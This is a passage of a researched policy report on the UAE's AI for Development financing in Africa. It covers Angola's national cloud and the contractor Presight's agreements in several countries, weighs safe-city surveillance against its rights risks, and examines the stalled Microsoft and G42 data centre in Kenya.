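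- Serpro, Brazil's state computing company, has a contract to advise Angola's finance ministry on managing its own data centres.
- The president also approved a $1.3 million licence renewal for government e-mail, web domains and portals, which IMA manages, according to Novo Jornal's *Governo vai renovar licenças de portais e e-mails do Estado*.

Some of this spending would be needed even with a national cloud. A ministry needs a working network to reach the cloud, and e-mail software needs a licence wherever it runs. A finance ministry might also have good reasons to keep its payment systems separate. But Pedro planned to move all the ministries' data centres to the new platform and reduce overlapping spending on new ones. The tender for another data centre is the clearest sign that this has not fully happened.

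Less is known about the analytical platform, the part of the contract closest to AI. At the foundation-stone ceremony, Francisco Gonçalves, the supplier's Africa director, said the company would process data from different sources in real time to help leaders make decisions faster. (ANGOP's English text calls the supplier "Frisfart", apparently a garbled "Presight".) By August 2025 the official description no longer included the platform. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Exports Office highlights strategic role in Angola* (2025) says the loan paid for two data centres and a cloud platform but does not mention the analytical platform, and neither do the main reports of the opening.

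The government could be using the platform internally, or the platform could be late or cancelled. Whether it is in use matters to Angolans because a system that combines records from many ministries can reveal much more about a person than one ministry's records can. The uncertainty also limits what the project can show about AI for Development. ADEX and Presight have shown that they can finance and finish a government data centre in Africa, but there is not yet public evidence of an AI system in use there.

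### Who controls the data

At the opening, Oliveira called the project an assertion of Angola's digital sovereignty and said that state and public data remained protected under national jurisdiction. Digital sovereignty has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a state can decide who sees its data, keep its systems running and replace a supplier without needing another country's permission. There is good evidence for the minister's claim on where the data is stored, partial evidence on who runs the system, and almost none on encryption keys or the freedom to change supplier.

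Both data centres are on Angolan soil, so Angolan courts and police can reach whatever data ministries have moved there. That is a gain if the ministries previously stored it abroad. But according to allAfrica's *Angola* (2026), specialists at a conference in Luanda in November 2026 argued that the location of servers is not enough, and that real control depends on being able to manage, audit, recover and transfer data securely.

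Administrator access is the most important remaining point because administrators can create, copy or delete other people's systems. Someone with the highest level of access could copy a ministry's database from another country. Oliveira said in 2024 that INFOSI would manage the cloud "both technically and administratively", and according to Benamara's account of the opening, qualified national staff operate it, so Angolans probably do the daily work. It is not known whether Presight's engineers keep accounts for remote support, as suppliers of complex systems often do, or whether INFOSI checks what they do with them.

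Encryption can reduce this risk by scrambling stored data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A foreign engineer can then replace a faulty disk without being able to read its contents, provided Angola alone holds the keys. Keeping the disk in Luanda gives much less protection if the supplier has them too. Neither the government nor Presight appears to have said who holds the keys. Even well-protected keys are only a partial defence, because most systems have to unscramble data while they work on it.

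The minister was cautious about maintenance. He said that training remained a central priority and that Angolan technicians had been training in the UAE and China. A country buying its first system of this kind has to learn from someone, so this doesn't in itself show dependence. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reported that in August he praised young Angolans' part in running the backup centre and said it would also take trainees. But no public figure shows how many people have qualified, and no published support contract shows how much work Presight still does.

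Brazil's state industrial development agency says that a country's residents and national institutions should develop and maintain its national cloud, and that a legal right to see the source code is not enough without the skill to use it (ABDI, 2026). By that standard, INFOSI's own staff should be able to rebuild Angola's system after a serious failure if Presight's engineers are unavailable. Learning to operate a supplier's product is a good start, but learning to repair or replace it is harder.

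ABDI also wants the Brazilian cloud to work with equipment from several manufacturers, so that a trade dispute or one foreign company's decision cannot cut off supplies. Public accounts of the Angolan project do not name the makers of its servers or software. The training in China suggests that Angola may depend on Chinese technology as well as an Emirati contractor.

To change supplier, Angola would also need its data in a format that other systems can read, software licences that remain valid without Presight, and Presight's help during the handover. No contract terms covering these needs appear to be public. Angola would still owe ADEX for the system it had replaced.

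New laws may strengthen the government's position. Angola now has a legal framework for cybersecurity, a national strategy and a National Cybersecurity Council, according to allAfrica's *Angola Lays Groundwork to Strengthen National Cybersecurity Infrastructure* (2026). Oliveira acknowledged in October that laws and institutions were "only part of the path". For example, a law can forbid a supplier to copy data, but somebody still has to check the access logs to detect copying.

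### The contract award and outside scrutiny

It is unclear how Angola chose Presight for its national cloud. Angolan law provides six procurement procedures, from a public tender to simplified and emergency contracting, and exempts some contracts from the usual rules, according to Legal 500's *Public Procurement* (2026). No tender notice, record of rival bids or statement of which procedure the government used appears to be public.

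Angola probably did not hold an open international competition. Presight signed the memorandum in 2021, and the loan that followed was for a project Presight would carry out. Since ADEX finances only Emirati exports, Angola could at most have asked other Emirati companies to bid. By contrast, the World Bank-funded data centre tender was open to any firm or consortium, and its bidding documents include a form for disclosing a company's real owners.

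No audit of the project by Angola's Court of Auditors seems to be available, and no detailed Angolan criticism of the contract has been found. The closest is a general warning at the November conference from William Oliveira, who runs the technology company TIS. He said that sovereignty should not be confused with "confining" information in local data centres that cannot expand or connect to others. He argued that such isolated systems could put services at risk in a major failure, and called for more investment in distributed computing. He is not reported to have been talking about the government's cloud, and technology companies like his may hope to sell distributed computing.

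The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the deal was good, because outsiders have little to examine without the contract, a price breakdown or the loan terms.

Other governments are nevertheless treating the project as a model. In June 2026 Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, toured the centre while her country was planning its own, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia encouraged by Angola on datacentre establishment*. She visited about six weeks after it opened, too early to know whether the cloud would save money.

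### How many such projects $1 billion would buy

$1 billion would pay for eleven projects the size of Angola's, at about $90 million each. The roughly $100 million that ADEX said in November 2026 was being deployed would pay for one. Money from co-lenders could raise both numbers.

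## Government systems in Togo, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda and other countries

Besides the work in Angola, Mansoor Al Mansoori of G42 International named three African projects at the November 2026 forum: safe city infrastructure in Togo and national-scale projects in Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. A safe city system connects street cameras and sensors to a police control room. The National's account of the speech, on a page made with ADEX, gives no contract, price or lender for any of the three. Only the Ugandan project has a known contract, which Uganda's government awarded before the UAE announced the $1 billion.

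Presight, the G42 subsidiary that built Angola's cloud, has also signed memoranda of understanding with Gabon and Burkina Faso. The table shows what is public about the five countries as of early December 2026.

| Country | Subject | Memorandum with Presight | Contract with Presight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | Safe city system | None found | None found |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Public administration, digital strategy | Two, July 2025 | None found |
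| Uganda | Cybersecurity, government cloud | May 2025 | Data centre, third quarter of 2025 |
| Gabon | AI in public administration | Renewed February 2026 | None found |
| Burkina Faso | Public services, treasury, cybersecurity | September 2025 | None found |

No price, lender or finished system appears to have been made public for any of these projects. ADEX could be financing one without announcing it, so it is not known whether the $1 billion is involved in Togo, Côte d'Ivoire or Uganda. Gabon and Burkina Faso have no known purchase that ADEX could finance.

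### What a memorandum commits each side to

Uganda's memorandum has the most published detail. Presight signed it with the National Information Technology Authority (NITA-U), the agency responsible for government computing, during a visit by the UAE's foreign minister. According to Presight (2025), NITA-U agreed to choose the priority projects and set up a steering committee that would include the finance ministry. Presight agreed to provide technical expertise and study whether the projects were feasible. The notice from NITA-U (2025) lists the same duties. Neither text mentions a purchase, a price or a loan, so Uganda could work with Presight for months without buying anything.

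The memorandum still gives Presight an advantage over other suppliers. It covers cost assessments for the chosen projects and ways to "optimise" how the government buys computing services. Presight, which hopes to sell Uganda a cloud system, is therefore helping to decide whether the country needs one and what it should cost. The government could protect itself by asking an independent engineer to check the studies or by inviting rival bids, but it is not publicly known whether it did either.

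Presight's similar memorandum with Montenegro's interior ministry shows what the work involves. Zawya's *Presight and Montenegro sign MOU to advance AI-enabled national infrastructure* describes three phases: Presight and the government carry out a national feasibility study, then map the state's existing systems and data, and then write a detailed plan for building the new platform. By the end, Presight knows which databases the ministry holds and how they work, which gives it a large advantage over a competitor that first learns of the project from a tender notice.

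A government that wants to go ahead after all this still has to choose a supplier, sign a priced contract, and find the money. Albania has reached that stage. Presight (2026) told investors in February that Albania's interior ministry had signed a $114 million contract in late 2025 for a smart city and police command system covering 20 cities and the country's borders.

Presight has not disclosed the value of its work in Uganda. On an August 2026 call, its finance chief, Ram Meyoor, said that customer confidentiality agreements prevent it from discussing specific contract values, but that a three-year contract averages about $100 million (Presight, 2026). The Albanian deal shows that customers and supplier can agree to publish a price, and an African government that borrows for such a system could ask to publish its price too.

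### Uganda's data centre

Presight won its first contract in Uganda in the third quarter of 2025, less than five months after the memorandum. On a company call on 13 November, chief executive Thomas Pramotedham described the contract as the foundation of a smart city project, starting with a data centre (Presight, 2025). He mentioned it together with Alpha X, a Dubai company with which Presight is developing smart city and public safety products.

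A smart city project needs a data centre early on because video takes up a lot of storage. A camera that sends four megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day. If a city has 2,000 of these cameras and keeps the footage for 30 days, it needs about 2.6 million gigabytes of storage, almost a third of the capacity of Angola's national backup centre. It also needs processors to run the software that searches the footage.

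The contract was signed at least seven weeks before the UAE announced AI for Development. The initiative could still be funding the project, because ADEX usually lends after the supplier and buyer have signed their contract. Uganda may instead be paying from its own budget or borrowing from someone else. The data centre's size, location and completion date do not appear to be public either, so it is unclear whether construction has started.

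Uganda can expect Presight to propose more projects. Meyoor told investors that a first project in a new country has a lower margin because much of the price covers infrastructure and installation. Later phases contain more software and have higher margins. Pramotedham calls this approach "land-and-expand". It can also benefit the customer, since a second system costs less if it runs on servers the government already owns. But a rival then has to make its software work on the first supplier's equipment, and the government has less bargaining power.

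Angola has reached this stage, and Presight says talks on a second phase are advanced. On the same call, Pramotedham described the first phase as a national public safety deployment and Meyoor described it as a national cloud and public services platform. The second phase would be with a different Angolan institution, which neither man named. If the second phase is a police system, a loan that ADFD said would pay for data centres and analysis will have helped make it possible.

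### Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso and Gabon

On 2 April 2026 Presight announced memoranda with the governments of Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso and Gabon, and WAM (2026) reported them as new agreements. But Presight had already signed memoranda with the same Ivorian and Burkinabè ministries in 2025, and the Gabonese memorandum was a renewal. WAM gives no signing date for the Ivorian and Burkinabè memoranda. Presight may have signed new versions, but it seems more likely that it announced existing documents together.

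The announcement ends by mentioning the $1 billion AI for Development initiative, but only as background, alongside a $10 billion programme from the African Development Bank and the United Nations. It does not say that either will pay for Presight's work, though a reader could easily conclude that the $1 billion had produced the three agreements. The 2025 Ivorian and Burkinabè documents also predate the initiative.

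Côte d'Ivoire signed its two memoranda on 10 July 2025 at a technology forum in Abidjan. *Digital Development* (2025), an Ivorian news report, describes both as non-binding. One covers the modernisation of public administration, and the other the national digital strategy. *Côte d’Ivoire Signs AI Partnership to Modernize Public Services* (Njoya, 2025) notes that the existing five-year strategy was about to expire. Presight could therefore advise on the next plan and later compete for the work in it.

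Anne Désirée Ouloto, the minister for public administration, called the partnership a "critical turning point" and said it would help build a more transparent, data-driven administration. Al Mansoori's "national-scale" project may have resulted from the partnership, but no contract appears to be public. In February 2026 the government also approved a $152 million loan for broadband, online public services and training, according to Ecofin Agency's *Côte d’Ivoire Secures $152 Million to Speed Up Digital Transformation* (2026). Nothing public links that loan to Presight or ADEX.

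Burkina Faso's digital minister, Aminata Zerbo/Sabané, signed an agreement with Presight in Abu Dhabi on 19 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *Burkina Faso and UAE Forge Digital Cooperation Agreement* (2025). WAM later reported that the two sides will "explore" AI systems for public services, treasury management and cybersecurity. It also mentioned an "AI Expert Factory" to train engineers and a centre for start-ups in the capital, Ouagadougou, but gave no budget for either.

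Burkina Faso was still looking for money in May 2026, when the minister presented 12 digital projects to the African Development Bank, according to *Burkina Faso Expands Digital Partnerships as AfDB Eyes Strategic Projects* (Njoya, 2026). Some work is going ahead without foreign loans. The 2026 state budget is paying for contracts worth €13.9 million, which include stronger data centres and a better government network (French Treasury, 2026). That is about a sixth of an average Presight contract, so a government can make some improvements for much less than the price of a national platform.

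Gabon has made the least visible progress so far. It renewed its memorandum on 6 February 2026, but future agreements will determine the projects, methods and investment, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Gabon Partners with UAE's Presight to Deploy AI in Public Administration* (2026). The earlier memorandum does not appear to have led to a published contract.

These agreements can make Presight's African business look larger than it is. iAfrica (2026) counts at least 11 African markets, but that total includes pilots and memoranda as well as Angola's completed data centres. Revenue is a better guide to work done. iAfrica reports that Presight's revenue outside the UAE rose 130 per cent in 2025, to 1.17 billion dirhams (about $319 million). On its investor calls in November 2025 and February 2026, the company linked its growth abroad to projects in Angola, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Albania.

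### Togo's safe city project

Even less is known about Togo than about the countries with memoranda. It is unclear from Al Mansoori's remark at the forum whether cameras are already on the streets, on order or only under discussion. Togo is also missing from the list of African markets in Presight's April 2026 announcement. The deal may be more recent than the announcement, another G42 company may be responsible for it, or the list may be incomplete.

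ADEX is a plausible lender because it has lent to Togo before. ADFD's *ADEX signs AED92 million financing agreement with Togo* (2022) records the $25 million loan for a solar park and an earlier $10 million loan that year. A safe city system would probably be a much larger commitment. If it cost as much as Presight's average contract, it would be nearly three times the two loans combined and would by itself account for the roughly $100 million that ADEX says it is deploying. But no official has said that the money went to a safe city system in Togo.

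### From the camera to the police response

Safe city systems differ in their details, but one that uses facial recognition generally works like this:

1. A camera films a street and sends the video to a data centre, with the time and place.
2. Software finds a face in the picture and turns its features into a string of numbers.
3. The software compares those numbers with the ones for each person on a watch-list. If two sets are similar enough, it sends an alert to the control room.
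4. An operator looks at both pictures and decides whether they show the same person.
5. A dispatcher sends the nearest patrol, and the officers check the person's identity.
6. The system stores the video and a record of the match, so that investigators can search them later.

Number plates are simpler because the software only has to read the plate and check it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

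The fourth step matters because even accurate software makes many mistakes when it checks a whole city. Suppose the cameras scan 300,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every 10,000. That produces 30 false alerts. If five people on the watch-list also walk past and the software recognises four of them, the control room receives 34 alerts, only four of them correct. An operator who approves every alert without looking carefully would send officers after 30 innocent people that day. The police can require a closer match before the software sends an alert, but then they will miss more people on the watch-list.

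Systems can deliver much of the benefit that suppliers promise without recognising anyone. When a caller reports a road accident, an operator can open the nearest camera, see how many vehicles are involved and send the right number of ambulances. Presight's plan for Montenegro would put traffic, public safety, environmental and emergency data on a single platform, so that different services could respond to the same information.

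That single platform also worries critics. A traffic camera installed to reduce congestion can record who drove to a political meeting. A police officer can use several months of stored number-plate readings to work out where a person lives, works and prays. The same equipment can manage traffic and track people, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on who can add names to the watch-list, who can search old footage, and how long the police keep it.

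### The argument for these systems

Governments and suppliers mostly justify these systems on grounds of safety and speed. Presight told investors that its system in Albania would improve road safety and help emergency services respond more effectively. Montenegro's interior minister, Danilo Šaranović, expects better public safety and closer coordination between agencies. These are reasonable aims for African cities too, especially where control room staff cannot easily tell where ambulances are or which roads are blocked.

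Abu Dhabi's government renewed its own safe city platform from Presight in 2026, and the company reports that every UAE customer for its core government systems has renewed. This is good evidence that the technology works well enough for those customers, but weaker evidence of what would happen in Lomé, Togo's capital, where the government has much less money for maintenance and for officers to act on the alerts.

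The company's products go beyond emergency response. Its agreement with the Abu Dhabi police covers what Pramotedham described as proactive crime prevention, real-time threat detection and predictive analytics. Predictive systems use past records to estimate where crime is likely or who may be involved. If the police have mostly patrolled poor districts, most recorded crime will come from there, and the software's predictions may keep directing patrols to the same places. It is not known whether any African customer has bought these policing products.

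### What researchers found in 11 countries

The broadest evidence on such systems in Africa comes from a report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, and members of the African Digital Rights Network. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as the most comprehensive analysis yet of public-space surveillance on the continent. The report covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. At least some of the countries had their own specialist authors, and the evidence included court records.

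The researchers found that the 11 governments had spent more than $2 billion on surveillance technology built by Chinese companies. Nigeria ($470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million) accounted for more than half the total. Chinese banks financed much of this with cheap loans tied to equipment from suppliers such as Huawei, Hikvision and ZTE. ADEX's buyer's credits are also tied, and their terms are unpublished.

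The report found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced crime, and the court records showed few prosecutions based on their footage. The cameras might still deter some offences or help the police in ways that never reach a court. A government could test whether they reduce crime by installing them in some districts a year before others and comparing how crime changed in each. A country that borrows $100 million for a system should want such evidence before it signs, but after $2 billion of spending there is still very little of it.

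None of the 11 governments had assessed the risks to human rights before going ahead. CMS gives several examples of what followed:

- In Kenya, the authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and several of the activists were later victims of abduction.
- In Mozambique, the government put cameras in areas where the political opposition is concentrated.
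- In Zimbabwe, critics of the government fear that it is using facial recognition to target them.
- In Uganda, a company's technicians reportedly helped security agencies to intercept the opposition's communications.

The Kenyan example does not show that camera footage led to the abductions, and the Zimbabwean example is a fear, not a known case. The Ugandan example involves private messages rather than street cameras, but it is directly relevant to Presight's customers because it suggests that a foreign supplier's staff can become involved in spying on a government's opponents.

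Surveillance may also affect people whom the police never identify. Tony Roberts, who co-wrote the report, argues that it discourages peaceful protest and makes people less free to hold their governments to account. Someone who doesn't know whether the cameras can recognise faces may stay away from a march, and arrest records wouldn't show this effect. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the section on Algeria, observed that systems introduced as "smart city" projects often became the main tools of the security forces.

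Defenders of the systems can reply that the police need some way to find violent criminals. Roberts accepts that surveillance of terrorists and serious criminals can be justified, but he objects to watching everyone in order to find them. His co-author Wairagala Wakabi says that large-scale AI surveillance of public spaces is neither "legal, necessary, nor proportionate" as a way to provide security. This criticism would apply to a system that kept every face for a year, but much less to one that kept only its readings of stolen cars' plates and deleted all others at once.

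The report is less informative about Emirati companies. Its spending figures are for Chinese technology, and CMS mentions the UAE only among several countries whose companies are competing for contracts. The report does not cover Togo, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon or Burkina Faso. Three countries it does cover, Mauritius, Uganda and Zambia, are also on Presight's list of African markets, but this does not mean that Presight supplied the systems the researchers studied.

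The findings on rights probably still apply to Emirati systems, because in most of the examples the harm came from how a government used its equipment, and a different supplier would not have changed the laws or the police force. A supplier can make some difference, for instance by building in records of every search or refusing to sell facial recognition to a force with a history of abuse. No African contract has been published, so nobody can check whether Presight does either.

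### Togo's camera register

On 27 March 2026, Togo's data protection authority, the IPDCP, opened an online system where individuals, businesses and government agencies must register their video surveillance. Togo First's *Togo adds video surveillance registration to public services platform* (2026) reports that the authorities want to make people and property safer in a fast-growing city and to prevent abuse of unregulated cameras.

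The rule's most important feature is that it includes government agencies. If it applies to the police as it does to a shopkeeper, the state would have to declare a safe city system to the regulator. The announcement does not mention a national security exemption, though there may be one elsewhere in Togolese law.

Registration lets the regulator know which cameras exist, but misuse usually happens later, when someone adds a name to a watch-list or searches old footage. To detect that, the IPDCP would need access to the system's search records and staff who can interpret them. It would also need to be willing to challenge the security services. The authority began work only in March 2025, and its president, Bédiani Béléi, is a lieutenant colonel. That does not prove that it lacks independence, but a dispute with the police over a large foreign-built system would be difficult for it so early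 on.

Bulelani Jili, a Georgetown University academic quoted by CMS, warns that new laws can make matters worse because governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance and criminalise ordinary people. In Togo, a useful sign would be whether the IPDCP ever publishes the number of government cameras on its register or orders an agency to switch any off.

### Togo's other suppliers

Togo's government also works with partners other than the UAE. On 16 October 2026, a month before Al Mansoori's speech, it signed a memorandum with Huawei on connectivity, smart transport and smart customs, with no published value, according to *Togo Signs Digital Deal With Huawei* (Ncube, 2026). Huawei had already built the government's computer network with the Chinese loan.

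In May 2026 the Polish development bank BGK also agreed to lend about €24 million, with a European Union guarantee, for a security technology centre in Lomé, according to allAfrica's *Le Togo construit sa forteresse numérique avec l'Europe*. The borrower is Cyber Defense Africa, a joint venture owned 68 per cent by the Togolese state and 32 per cent by the Polish company Asseco Data Systems. Cyber Defense Africa also plans to operate drones made in Togo, according to its *Made-in-Togo Drones, Powered by Africa Drone Company* (2026).

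The Polish arrangement differs from a buyer's credit in useful ways. The amount, the lender and the ownership shares are public, so a Togolese journalist or member of parliament can find out who is paying for the security centre. Togo also owns most of the company responsible for it. The centre could still cause harm, and drones raise many of the same privacy questions as street cameras.

Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to force the government to accept high prices or poor repair service, but it also creates more work. If cameras from one company send video over a second company's network to a third company's control room, the government needs its own engineers to connect the systems and work out which company is responsible when something fails. It also has to track which foreign staff can see the data at each point.

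The Huawei memorandum includes smart transport, which overlaps with the traffic systems that Presight sells elsewhere, so Togo could ask both companies for quotes. It would have to do this before accepting finance from either country, because an ADEX loan can only pay for an Emirati supplier.

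## The Microsoft and G42 data centre in Kenya, and the limits on building more

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field in Kenya's Rift Valley, as the main part of a $1 billion package of digital investment. This package is separate from the $1 billion AI for Development initiative, which the UAE launched 18 months later. G42 was to arrange the funding for the Kenyan package, and no ADEX loan for it is publicly known. Neither company has cancelled the data centre, but construction does not appear to have started by early December 2026.

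ADEX would likely face difficulties similar to this project's if African governments asked it to finance data centres big enough for advanced AI.

### From 100 megawatts to a gigawatt

Developers usually give a data centre's size in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many computers the building can run. In March 2024, the UAE's investment ministry signed a memorandum with Kenya covering up to 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) of data centres. The same month, G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt site with EcoCloud, a Kenyan developer, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya*. The site was in an industrial park owned by KenGen, Kenya's largest electricity producer.

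Two months later, Microsoft joined the announced plan. The data centre would run Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and businesses and governments across East Africa could rent computing power from it. Techweez (2024) reported a first phase of 100 megawatts, ready within two years, with a later goal of one gigawatt.

In its announcement, G42 gave no capacity and promised only that the service would open within 24 months of "definitive agreements". Kenya's technology ministry, Microsoft and G42 planned to sign only a letter of intent, which is similar to a memorandum of understanding, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington. No definitive agreement appears to be public, so the 24 months may never have begun.

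G42 described the $1 billion as an initial investment for a package that also included a Swahili and English AI model, a laboratory for start-ups in Nairobi, training and internet cables. Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy to encourage ministries and state companies to move their data to the cloud. The policy would have helped the data centre find customers, but it did not oblige Kenya to buy a fixed amount of computing.

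### Why construction has not started

Ruto blamed the electricity supply, telling local leaders in Nairobi in late April 2026 that to switch on the data centre "we would need to shut off power for half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts, so he was describing the one-gigawatt version, which would need a third of that. Peak demand in the year to June 2026 was 2,549 megawatts, according to KBC's *KenGen bets on geothermal power to attract industrial investment* (2026), so an extra gigawatt would have raised it by 39 per cent.

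The first phase, at 100 megawatts, would have been much easier to supply. It would have added about 4 per cent to peak demand, roughly as much as ordinary growth added in a few months. Thubron, in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*, gives the January record as 2,444 megawatts, 105 below the later one. KenGen also hopes to host a fertiliser plant in the same industrial park that would use 165 megawatts of geothermal power, according to Capital FM's *KenGen bets on geothermal power to attract Sh103bn fertiliser investment* (2026). The plant is only a proposal, but KenGen would have little reason to promote it if Olkaria could not supply 100 megawatts.

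A dispute over payment explains the delay better. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* cited anonymous sources who said that Microsoft and G42 had asked Kenya to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year. The talks broke down when the government could not promise as much as Microsoft wanted. John Tanui, the top civil servant at Kenya's technology ministry, confirmed much of this account. In Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre*, he said there were "some guarantees that the government cannot give", since cloud customers pay for what they use. Microsoft also wanted Kenya to bring in neighbouring countries as customers and to guarantee the network connections to them.

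A guarantee of this kind works much like a debt. If Kenya promised to buy $50 million of computing a year and its ministries used only $20 million, for example, the government would still owe the other $30 million. Unnamed officials told Semafor that the technology ministry asked the National Treasury for funding in 2025 but did not get approval. A buyer's credit from ADEX would not have solved this, because Kenya would have had to repay the loan even if the data centre attracted few customers.

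Ruto also had political reasons to talk about power. He was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other large projects, and he faces an election in 2027. But the problems of supplying electricity and finding customers are connected. Mwanaspoti reports that the project grew from 60 megawatts to 1,000 to serve the whole region, so Kenya had to supply more electricity and find more customers. NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment* instead describes the 60 megawatts as a separate EcoCloud facility, still under discussion in May.

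Kenyan officials have not given up on the larger project. Tanui insisted that it was "not failed or withdrawn" (Jaiswal, 2026), and Philip Thigo, the country's special technology envoy, also said it was still on (Lusige, 2026).

Later signs have been less encouraging. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre Microsoft's most stalled African project. In October, the company briefed Kenya's technology minister on changes that included cuts to its engineering staff in Nairobi. *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (iAfrica, 2026) says that Microsoft has not indicated any effect on the $1 billion package. The minister's list of topics discussed included digital infrastructure but did not name Olkaria. In November, KenGen said its industrial park had attracted five investors,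 in sectors including fertiliser, steel and fish feed, but did not mention a data centre.

### Power, cooling and fibre

An AI data centre needs power around the clock because its chips are too expensive to leave idle. Geothermal plants suit this better than solar or wind farms, since underground heat is available day and night. At full load, a 100-megawatt data centre would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for about 1.5 million households using 50 kilowatt-hours a month each.

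The comparison is awkward in Africa, where more than 600 million people have no electricity. Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, gave that figure at a conference in November, according to KBC's *Kenya seeks private investment to power Africa’s clean energy transition* (2026). Cancelling a data centre would not connect these people, because many live far from a power line or cannot afford a connection. A large customer that pays its bills can help a power company borrow to build new plants. The danger is that the data centre will open before the new plants do, leaving other users short of power.

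Kenya wants to reach 10,000 megawatts by 2030, more than three times its current capacity. KenGen plans to add 5,540 megawatts by 2034 but has not published a cost (Mann, 2026, *KenGen Seeks Investors for 5,540 Megawatts*). Its target for 2027 is about 250 megawatts, including a 100-megawatt battery, which stores electricity but does not generate it.

The site also needs a grid connection. A data centre next to a power station needs only a short line, but it still depends on the wider grid when the local plant stops for repairs. Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, proposes a $1.5 billion off-grid AI data centre in Mombasa (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The developer of an off-grid site has to pay for its own backup supply.

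Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Many operators do this by evaporating water in cooling towers, so a large data centre can compete with farms and homes for water. G42 promised water-saving technology at Olkaria but did not say how much water the site would use.

Olkaria is about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, which adds only roughly a millisecond to a signal's round trip over fibre. Keeping the connection reliable is harder. If a construction crew cuts the only cable, every customer loses service, so the site needs several separate routes, including some to other countries. G42 and its Emirati partners offered to help Kenya develop cables on land and under the sea.

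Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Whitehead's article on the Mombasa plan. The article also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the continent could expand from 0.4 to 2.2 gigawatts for $10 billion to $20 billion. By that estimate, Olkaria at its full size would have had two and a half times Africa's existing capacity.

Smaller projects in Kenya have moved faster. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, launched its NBO2 site in Nairobi in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). Nxtra, a subsidiary of the phone company Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre outside the capital in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. Tanui said other data centres had asked the government only for power, connectivity and security. The experts in allAfrica's *Africa's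 AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) draw the same lesson from the Olkaria case. But only two of Kenya's 19 data centres can handle AI work, according to figures in Mwanaspoti.

### How much capacity $1 billion would buy

Mwanaspoti puts the cost of building a data centre at over $10 million per megawatt, or over $20 million for one suited to AI. At those prices, $1 billion would pay for at most 100 megawatts of ordinary data centres or 50 megawatts of AI data centres. The estimates do not appear to include the chips, which can cost more than the building.

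The price of a fully equipped data centre depends on which chips the buyer chooses and what discount it gets. The last two rows of the table therefore use assumed prices for chips, servers and networking to show how quickly the capacity shrinks.

| What the money pays for | Building, per megawatt | Equipment, per megawatt | Capacity for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building only | $10 million | None | 100 megawatts |
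| AI building only | $20 million | None | 50 megawatts |
| AI building with cheaper equipment | $20 million | $20 million (assumed) | 25 megawatts |
| AI building with costlier equipment | $20 million | $30 million (assumed) | 20 megawatts |

On the last assumption, AI for Development's entire budget would pay for one data centre less than half the size of Nxtra's. The roughly $100 million that ADEX said was being deployed would pay for two megawatts of capacity. That could still be useful to a government that wants to run existing AI models for its own ministries, which takes far less computing than training new ones.

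At the same prices, the original $1 billion could have covered only a small part of Olkaria. Buildings for a gigawatt of AI capacity would cost at least $20 billion, excluding chips. Even the 100-megawatt first phase would have cost about $2 billion at the higher building price, so it would have needed more money from Microsoft or other investors.

### Customers and shared data centres

At ADEX's November 2026 forum, Afreximbank's director for digital business said demand is often scarcer than funding, and gave Nigeria as an example. The country's central bank recently required companies to keep regulated payment data in Nigeria. He said this had started a rush for local data-centre capacity and brought in hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, Gulf News reported.

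The rule creates customers for data centres in Nigeria by ruling out storage abroad. A bank that kept its payment records in Europe now has to rent space in Nigeria, and so do its competitors. A developer can then show a lender signed rental contracts from several of them as the source of repayments. "Once there's demand, then investment usually follows demand," the Afreximbank director said.

His investment figure was a remark on a panel. Under the rule, banks may pay more for local storage, and if it forbids keeping a copy abroad, they lose the protection of having one. Payment records need ordinary servers and storage more than AI chips, so Nigeria's example shows that a government can create demand for data centres but is weaker evidence of demand for AI.

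Smaller countries would find it hard to copy Nigeria. If five countries each needed two megawatts and kept their data at home, they would have to build five small data centres, each with its own backup power, security and engineers. Sharing a single ten-megawatt site would be cheaper, but only possible if their laws let the data cross borders. Afreximbank therefore wants regional data policies instead of separate national ones, with support from the African Continental Free Trade Agreement.

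Sharing a data centre raises the question of whose law applies to the data. Microsoft and G42 proposed a "trusted data zone" for Olkaria, in which other countries' data could be stored in Kenya but remain under those countries' laws. Uganda, for instance, could keep its tax records there, and a Kenyan agency would have to go through Ugandan law to see them. Uganda would still have to trust Kenya to respect the arrangement, since the servers would be in Kenya. Every participating government would also have to agree to it, and Tanui said that Kenya could not make decisions for other jurisdictions.

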